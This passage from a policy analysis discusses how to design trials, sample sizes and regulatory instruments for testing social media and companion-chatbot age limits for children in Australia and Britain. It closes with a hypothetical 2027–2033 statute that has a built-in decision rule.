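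A cut-off based on birth date would be more informative. If a law barred companion chatbots for everyone born after January 1, 2015, until they turned 16, children born in December 2014 could use them for years while children born a few weeks later could not. Researchers could compare the two groups at 18 or even 25. Such a rule would also avoid taking accounts away from children who already have them. Barnes and colleagues suspect that the Australian limit will most benefit children who have not yet started using social media.

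The fourth design is a lottery among schools or year groups. It keeps friends together, so a girl who quits Snapchat with her whole year does not lose touch with her friends, as she would if she quit by herself. A school can control only what happens on its premises, though, so a trial of what children do at home depends on their families' cooperation.

### How many children a study needs

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. When they compare two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is about 15.7 divided by the square of the effect in standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations therefore takes about 1,570 people per group.

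That figure applies when children are randomly assigned individually. If whole schools are assigned, the study needs more children, because pupils in the same school resemble each other and each extra pupil adds less information. The intracluster correlation measures this resemblance as the share of variation in scores that lies between schools. If it is 0.02 and each school supplies 100 pupils, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + (100 − 1) × 0.02, or 2.98. Each group then needs about 4,680 pupils, or 47 schools. Taking 200 pupils from each school would only reduce the number of schools per group from 47 to 40, so it is better to recruit more schools than more pupils in each.

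These numbers hold only if the rule changes every child's behavior. If it changes only some children's, the average effect shrinks in proportion to their share, and the required sample grows with the inverse square of that share. When half the children change their behavior, for example, the sample must be four times as large.

| Share of children whose behavior changes | Average effect, if those children change by 0.1 | Children per group, assigned separately | Schools of 100 pupils per group |
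|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1 | 1,570 | 47 |
| Half | 0.05 | 6,280 | 188 |
| One in ten | 0.01 | 157,000 | 4,680 |

The last row is close to what happened in Australia, where the share of children with accounts fell by ten percentage points. England has only about 3,500 state secondary schools, so no school trial there could detect such an effect. The Australian survey couldn't detect it either. Even setting aside its lack of a comparison group, the smallest average change it could detect with 500 families answering twice is about 0.13 standard deviations, under typical assumptions.

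The simplest remedy is to enforce the rule properly before measuring its effect on health. Researchers can also recruit only children the rule is likely to affect. About a quarter of the Australian children who had an account before the law no longer had one three months later. In a study limited to children who had accounts before the law, the average effect would be 0.025 instead of 0.01, and each group would need about 25,000 children instead of 157,000.

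Only national records cover enough children to show the effects that are hardest to detect. Australia has more than 300,000 children in each year of age, and the regulator intends to analyze anonymous health and school data on the whole population alongside its survey. Comparing antidepressant prescriptions just below and just above age 16 could reveal a difference that no survey would, but it would miss unhappy children who never see a doctor.

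### Britain's trials and its age limit

A school-based trial in Britain is testing limits on social media use, but not the country's new law. Researchers in Bradford, working with Amy Orben and funded by the health charity Wellcome, designed it for about 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15 in ten secondary schools. An app on half the pupils' phones limits social media to an hour a day and blocks it overnight, while the other half get a version that only records their use. The researchers assign whole year groups at random and plan to compare anxiety, sleep and time spent with friends after six weeks. They expected to publish the first results in the summer of 2027.

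If the 4,000 pupils are spread over 30 year groups that resemble the schools in the example above, the trial could detect an effect of about 0.17 standard deviations. Surveying the same pupils before and after would let the trial detect a smaller effect. The trial should give good evidence about whether a strict time limit helps over a few weeks. But it tests a limit of an hour a day rather than a ban, and families who agree to install the app may be keener on limits than others.

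In March 2026 the government also announced its own pilots, with about 300 teenagers. Parents in one group would block social media apps, a second group's apps would stop working after an hour a day, a third group's would be unavailable overnight, and a fourth group would carry on as usual. With about 75 in each group, the pilots could reliably detect only effects of nearly half a standard deviation or more, which is much larger than anyone expects. They can still show whether parents manage to set the controls and how teenagers get around them.

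The government announced an age limit of 16 in June without waiting for the Bradford results. The limit will apply from May 26, 2027, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Childhood first* (2026). Parliament still has to approve the regulations, according to *UK Youth Social Media Ban Restricts Access Without Making the Internet Safer* (2026), a critical statement from the think tank ITIF. The British limit may be easier to evaluate than the Australian one for two reasons. Platforms must use "highly-effective" age checks, so more children should lose access, and the government expects the limit to cover Pinterest, which more Australian children started using after their law took effect.

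A comparison group will be harder to find because the limit starts everywhere on the same day. The Bradford pupils who kept ordinary access will come under it too, so their trial can't show what happens over several years. The government also plans overnight curfews and autoplay turned off by default for 16- and 17-year-olds. If these begin soon after the age limit, people just above the cut-off will also be under new rules. Starting the curfews a year later would keep this older group usable as a comparison.

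The evaluation of the British limit is mostly separate from the rule itself. EconoTimes' *Wellcome Funds 10 Projects to Assess UK Social Media Limits for Children* (2026) reports that the charity is giving £9.3 million to ten studies, which together are expected to involve more than 300,000 young people. They will compare mental health before and after the limit. Because Wellcome announced the money six months before the limit starts, the teams have time to collect baseline data. In Australia, the regulator did not have time to recruit a large enough random sample and had to rely partly on commercial survey panels.

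The ten studies address different questions, so their participants can't simply be added together to detect the tiny effect in the last row of the table, even though the total seems large enough. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the limit's effects from those of other changes in 2027. A government that wanted better evidence could still enforce the limit early in some areas chosen by lottery.

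British ministers have a general duty to review such rules. Under a 2015 law, regulations that affect businesses must normally include a clause requiring a review within five years, unless ministers explain why that would be inappropriate. The law doesn't require anyone to collect data on children. A review in 2032 would come after every child who was 11 in May 2027 had turned 16.

### When is it right to test a policy on children?

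A government can ban a product for all 13-year-olds without asking an ethics committee, but researchers who want to ban it for a randomly chosen half of them need the committee's approval and usually parental consent. Many people share the intuition behind this difference. Meyer and colleagues (2019) found that people often objected to an experiment comparing two policies even when they had no objection to either policy alone. The intuition has some basis, because voters can remove a government but not a research team. However, an unevaluated ban exposes more children to a possible mistake than a trial does.

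Assigning children by lottery is easiest to justify when informed people don't know which option is better, as happens near the break-even probability. The further the evidence moves from that point, the more the trial disadvantages one group. Ethics rules for research on minors generally add that the risk must be small unless the child stands to benefit directly, and that researchers should not study children when studying adults could answer the question.

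By this standard, a trial that asks teenagers to cut their social media use to an hour a day is clearly acceptable. A trial of whether a chatbot that gives self-harm instructions does any damage is unacceptable, because no reasonable person doubts that it does. Companion chatbots fall in between. Giving one to lonely 13-year-olds who have never used one would be hard to defend without first running a trial with older teenagers. Switching 13-year-olds who already use one to a plainer version would be much easier to defend, because the trial would not add to their exposure.

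Researchers normally seek consent from a parent and agreement, called assent, from the child. When an adolescent declined, Barnes and colleagues left them out without telling their parents, so that nobody had to explain a refusal at home. In the regulator's study, children aged 14 and over can decide for themselves whether researchers may link their records. When a lottery assigns a rule to a whole school or region, nobody there can opt out of the rule, just as nobody can opt out of an ordinary law, but families should still be able to refuse surveys and phone tracking.

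Requiring consent also limits the evidence researchers can collect. The Australian researchers invited 3,036 families to link their children's health records, and only 283 completed the steps. Those families probably differ from the rest. An ethics committee let the researchers use anonymous records for the whole population without asking everyone for consent. That exception is reasonable when no one can identify a child and the alternative is a study too small to help any child.

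A trial with children also needs a stopping rule, written before it begins. An independent committee looks at the results on set dates and ends the trial if one group is clearly doing worse. It should require stronger evidence at early looks than at the end, because repeated checking produces false alarms. Researchers who test their data five times at the usual 5% threshold have about a 14% chance of finding an effect that isn't there. The committee should act on weaker evidence for serious events such as suicide attempts than for changes in average mood, and someone has to follow up each serious event at once.

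Stopping rules protect children only against harms that appear during the trial. Protection against slower harms, such as depression at age 25, has to come from limiting how many children are exposed and how much time they spend on the product.

Fairness between cohorts remains a question, since the children in a trial take a risk so that later children won't have to. Delay also affects some of them more than others. If some regions start an under-16 rule a year late, an 11-year-old there loses one of five years under the rule, while a 15-year-old never comes under it. A government could reduce this inequality by staggering the start over months instead of years, or by using the birth-date design, which at least treats everyone of the same age the same way.

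Researchers can also make a trial fairer. They can draw schools from both rich and poor areas, and switch participants to whichever option does better while they are still young enough to benefit. If the feared harm is slow to appear, researchers owe participants long-term follow-up and help with any harm they find. Someone who joins a trial at 13 in 2027 will be 25 in 2039, so that follow-up has to be funded when the trial begins.

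## Choosing and combining the instruments

Researchers need a comparison group and baseline data before a rule starts, so lawmakers have to choose the study and the legal instruments together. The table compares five instruments.

An instrument protects the children now exposed if it changes what they can use before results arrive, and it produces evidence if it makes someone collect it. The "if nobody acts" column shows the legal position when neither the legislature nor the regulator acts, which is common.

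| Instrument | Protects the cohort now exposed? | Produces evidence? | If nobody acts | What the regulator must already have | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional rule | Yes | Only if it says who must study the effects | The rule stays | Power to change the rule | Nobody ever checks it |
| Sunset clause | Only while the rule lasts | No, but it sets a deadline | The rule ends | A study that reports before the vote | The date arrives without findings |
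| Adaptive licensing | Yes, most of it | Yes, from early users | Access usually stays at the current stage | Power to refuse and withdraw, and working age checks | The company finishes its study late and fights withdrawal |
| Study duty | No | Yes | The product stays on sale | Penalties that cost more than the study | Results come years late |
| Mandated data access | No | Yes, on use but hardly on well-being | The company keeps its records to itself, or deletes them | Secure systems and staff who can analyze the data | Researchers wait months, or ask for the wrong records |

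A legislature can easily create any of these duties, but someone has to carry them out. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (2026), a review of research, argues that safety responsibilities need matching authority, funding and staff.

Adaptive licensing is the only instrument that both protects children and produces evidence by itself, but no regulator has the power to use it on companion chatbots. Regulators therefore have to combine other instruments, which governments rarely do well. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, examined 32 American initiatives for revising existing rules. Only five both committed an agency to reconsider a rule and gathered new evidence for that purpose. In some of the others, agencies changed rules without studying them, and in others they studied rules without changing them. The highway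 safety agency, for example, published reports on how its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used one to adjust a rule.

The best-developed of the five deals with air pollution. Congress requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its health standards every five years, and outside scientists check the agency's summary of the evidence before officials decide. The agency has often missed the deadline, and it began several reviews only after lawsuits. But the reviews have led it to tighten some standards and relax others.

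### Matching the instrument to the problem

The choice depends first on how the probability of harm compares with the break-even probability. If the probability of harm is well below break-even, the regulator can allow the product, require data access and keep a small group of children unexposed. If it is well above, a provisional restriction with an exemption for a study is better. If the two are close, the regulator loses little by using a lottery to assign children to one policy or the other.

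Health economists use a similar method to decide whether a health service should pay for a new treatment. *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes four decisions: approve the treatment, approve it while research continues, allow it only in research, or reject it. A treatment that is probably worth its cost may still be allowed only in research if general use would make the necessary trial impossible and future patients would gain more from the trial than current patients would lose by waiting. The same reasoning supports testing a popular chatbot feature against a comparison group before every child has it, even if the feature is probably harmless.

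Claxton and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which approving a treatment that looks like poor value for money may be worthwhile because only general use can produce the evidence. A pilot in a few towns would be enough to measure effects that spread between friends, so those effects don't fit this case.

The choice of instrument also depends on how long a harm takes to appear. If it appears within a year or two, a staged release or a sunset clause can work, because the results arrive in time for the decision. If it takes a decade, the regulator should limit how many children are exposed, make companies keep their records and use a review clause.

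Economic models can make this choice look easier than it is. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that the best policy is to release an AI product at once if uncertainty about its harm to society is low. Otherwise, a limited number of people should test it before the regulator approves or withdraws it. But their model assumes that short-term harm differs from long-term harm only by random error. Depression at 25 doesn't fit that assumption, since a one-year test of 13-year-olds could look reassuring only because it ended before the depression appeared.

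Adaptive licensing suits a product that is not yet on sale. If millions of children already use the product, the regulator will usually do better to limit particular features and let some users keep them for comparison. The years of logs the company already holds also give the regulator an advantage it would not have with a new product.

A regulator without the power to approve products has to rely on feature limits, study duties and data access, or leave the matter to lawsuits. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) compares lawsuits with the power to approve and withdraw products. In its model, an unregulated company launches its product immediately and never withdraws it, because the company earns the same whether or not the product is harmful. The paper recommends liability for products that bring society little benefit beyond the company's own profit. It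 recommends against liability for very beneficial products, because the threat of damages discourages companies from developing them. Liability is also weak against slow harms, since a woman who becomes depressed at 25 could hardly prove that a chatbot she used at 13 was the cause.

### A statute from 2027 to 2033

Suppose that a million children turn 13 each year in some country, and that every 13- to 15-year-old there uses a companion chatbot. The country has passed a law that turns off the chatbots' long-term memory and unprompted messages for this age group from January 1, 2027. Parents can turn these features back on, and one in ten does.

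The law deals with immediate dangers in a separate, permanent part because regulators can test for them without a trial. Lawmakers can copy many existing provisions. All 12 state laws reviewed in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) require companies to detect users who express suicidal thoughts and refer them to help.

The age group matches one of the four that California's age signal will use, which *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) lists as under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and adult. A web browser may send no signal, so the hypothetical law adopts another California rule and requires companies to either determine a user's age or apply the limits to everyone.

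| Year | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2027 | The limits begin. By June 30 companies give an independent institute their usage logs from 2026 onward and start reporting incidents. In the fall the institute recruits 4,200 users born in 2013 and 2014. |
| 2028 | A lottery gives half of them both features for 12 months. The other half have neither. |
| 2029 | The institute publishes its interim reading by June 30, and the regulator announces its decision by September 30. |
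| 2030 | The decision takes effect on January 1. |
| 2031 | The institute surveys the volunteers again, at 17 and 18. |
| 2032 | The institute publishes its final report by December 31. |
| 2033 | The legislature votes by June 30. Without a new law, the limits end on December 31. |

If a quarter of the volunteers drop out, about 1,570 will remain in each group, enough to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. No volunteer turns 16 before the trial ends, so none becomes too old for the limits partway through. The logs show whether families in the group without the features have turned them on anyway.

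The incident reports cover dangers too rare for the trial to catch. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyzes 1,331 child-related AI incidents, all from voluntary collections of press, legal and advocacy reports. It finds no mandatory reporting channel for such incidents and recommends one with standard fields, including the child's age band.

The institute is separate from the regulator. McCray and colleagues found the same separation in all five of their successful cases. In American aviation, for example, one agency certifies aircraft and another determines why they crash.

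### The decision rule

The law defines the outcome in advance as a score for dependence on the chatbot after 12 months. The difference between the groups has a margin of error of about ±0.07 standard deviations.

- Loosen the rule if the whole range is below 0.1. Companies may then turn the features on for everyone, in half the regions from 2030 and in the rest from 2032, with a lottery deciding the order.
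- Tighten the rule if the whole range is above zero. Parents can then no longer turn the features on.
- Keep the rule if neither is true.

If the features really raise dependence by 0.1, the regulator has about an 80% chance of tightening the rule and a 2.5% chance of wrongly loosening it. If they have no effect, it has about an 80% chance of loosening the rule and a 2.5% chance of wrongly tightening it. Either way, the rule has roughly a one-in-six chance of staying as it is after the trial.

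Setting the figure at 0.1 is a value judgment rather than a statistical one, because lawmakers would have to decide how much extra dependence outweighs whatever children gain from a chatbot that remembers them.

Planned revision also has a drawback for companies. IRGC's *A short introduction to Planned Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2015) warns that periodic changes can make rules less predictable and discourage investment. Here companies know from the start when the rule could change and what result would change it, which removes much of that uncertainty.

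### Running it twice

Suppose the trial finds that the features raise dependence by 0.12 (range 0.05 to 0.19), and the regulator tightens the rule from January 2030. By then five cohorts, about 5 million children, have spent at least a year of their exposure window under the original limits. About 500,000 of them used the features because a parent turned them on. If lawmakers had waited for the trial before limiting anything, all 5 million would have had the features.

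If the legislature did not vote in 2033, the limits would lapse, and children who turned 13 in 2032 and 2033 would get harmful features while still in the window, as would every later cohort. The law therefore keeps the limits for one extra year if the regulator has tightened the rule and the legislature has not voted. Lawmakers may never need this safeguard, because the agencies and interest groups behind a rule are usually good at defending it, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Effectiveness of sunset legislation and review clauses*.

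Now suppose the trial finds a difference of 0.01, with a range from −0.06 to 0.08. The regulator loosens the rule in half the regions and keeps it in the other half as a comparison group, to check for effects that spread between friends. Children in the regions that keep the rule wait two more years for features that are probably harmless. If the regional comparison finds no harm either, the legislature can let the limits lapse.

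| Outcome | Cohorts under the original limits for at least a year | Cohorts under them for the whole window |
|---|---|---|
| Harm found | 5 | 1 |
| No harm found, early regions | 5 | 1 |
| No harm found, late regions | 7 | 3 |
| No decision until the law ends | 9 | 5 |

The interim decision in 2029 therefore matters more than the vote in 2033. If the features are harmless and the regulator acts only at the end, five cohorts go through the whole window under the limits instead of one, or three in the late regions.

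To study depression at age 25, the institute would have to follow the volunteers until 2038 and 2039, several years after the limits end. The permanent part of the law should therefore include both the duty to keep the logs and the funding for that follow-up.

### Three bad combinations

When a ban has an end date but no study, like California's ban on chatbot toys, lawmakers have the same estimate of the probability of harm when it expires as when they passed it. If their estimate was 20% and the break-even probability was 10%, the argument for the original ban also supports renewing it each time it expires. If they let it lapse, they expose children on the same evidence that persuaded them to pass it.

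If a regulator can't withdraw a product, the first stage of staged access can become a permanent release. Guerreiro and colleagues find that when a release can't be reversed, testing loses its value and the regulator can only allow the product or forbid it. Suppose 500,000 children a year, half of each cohort, may use a product that gives each child 1 unit of benefit, and a study then shows that it also does each child 10 units of harm. If the regulator can't stop sales, another 500,000 children a year will lose 9 units each, just as they would have without the study. The company also has little reason to finish the study, as delays in confirmatory drug studies show. Such a regulator should admit only the few thousand children a study needs.

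Reopening a decision may not always be worthwhile, even when a regulator has the power to withdraw approval. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) work out when a regulator should commit in advance not to reconsider its decision on an activity that is costly to undo and whose effects appear only after it begins. A regulator that makes this commitment for a children's product gives up its only remedy for later cohorts, so it should demand much stronger evidence at the start.

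The easiest mistake to make is starting data access after the vote it should inform, because different legislatures set the two dates. According to PolicyRisk, the SAFE BOTs Act, a House bill introduced in December 2025, would order a federal study of chatbots and minors' mental health, with a report due within four years of enactment. If the bill became law in mid-2027, the report could arrive as late as mid-2031, six months after California's toy ban ends. Another bill, H.R. 9948, would let university researchers with federal grants request company data stripped of identifying information. But according to PolicyRisk, the final report would be due up to a year after the research finishes, so lawmakers would have no fixed date to plan a vote around.

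If the hypothetical statute opened the logs in 2034 instead of 2027, the legislature would have to vote without them. By 2034, companies might also have deleted the records from 2026, the only ones that show how children used the features before the limits began.
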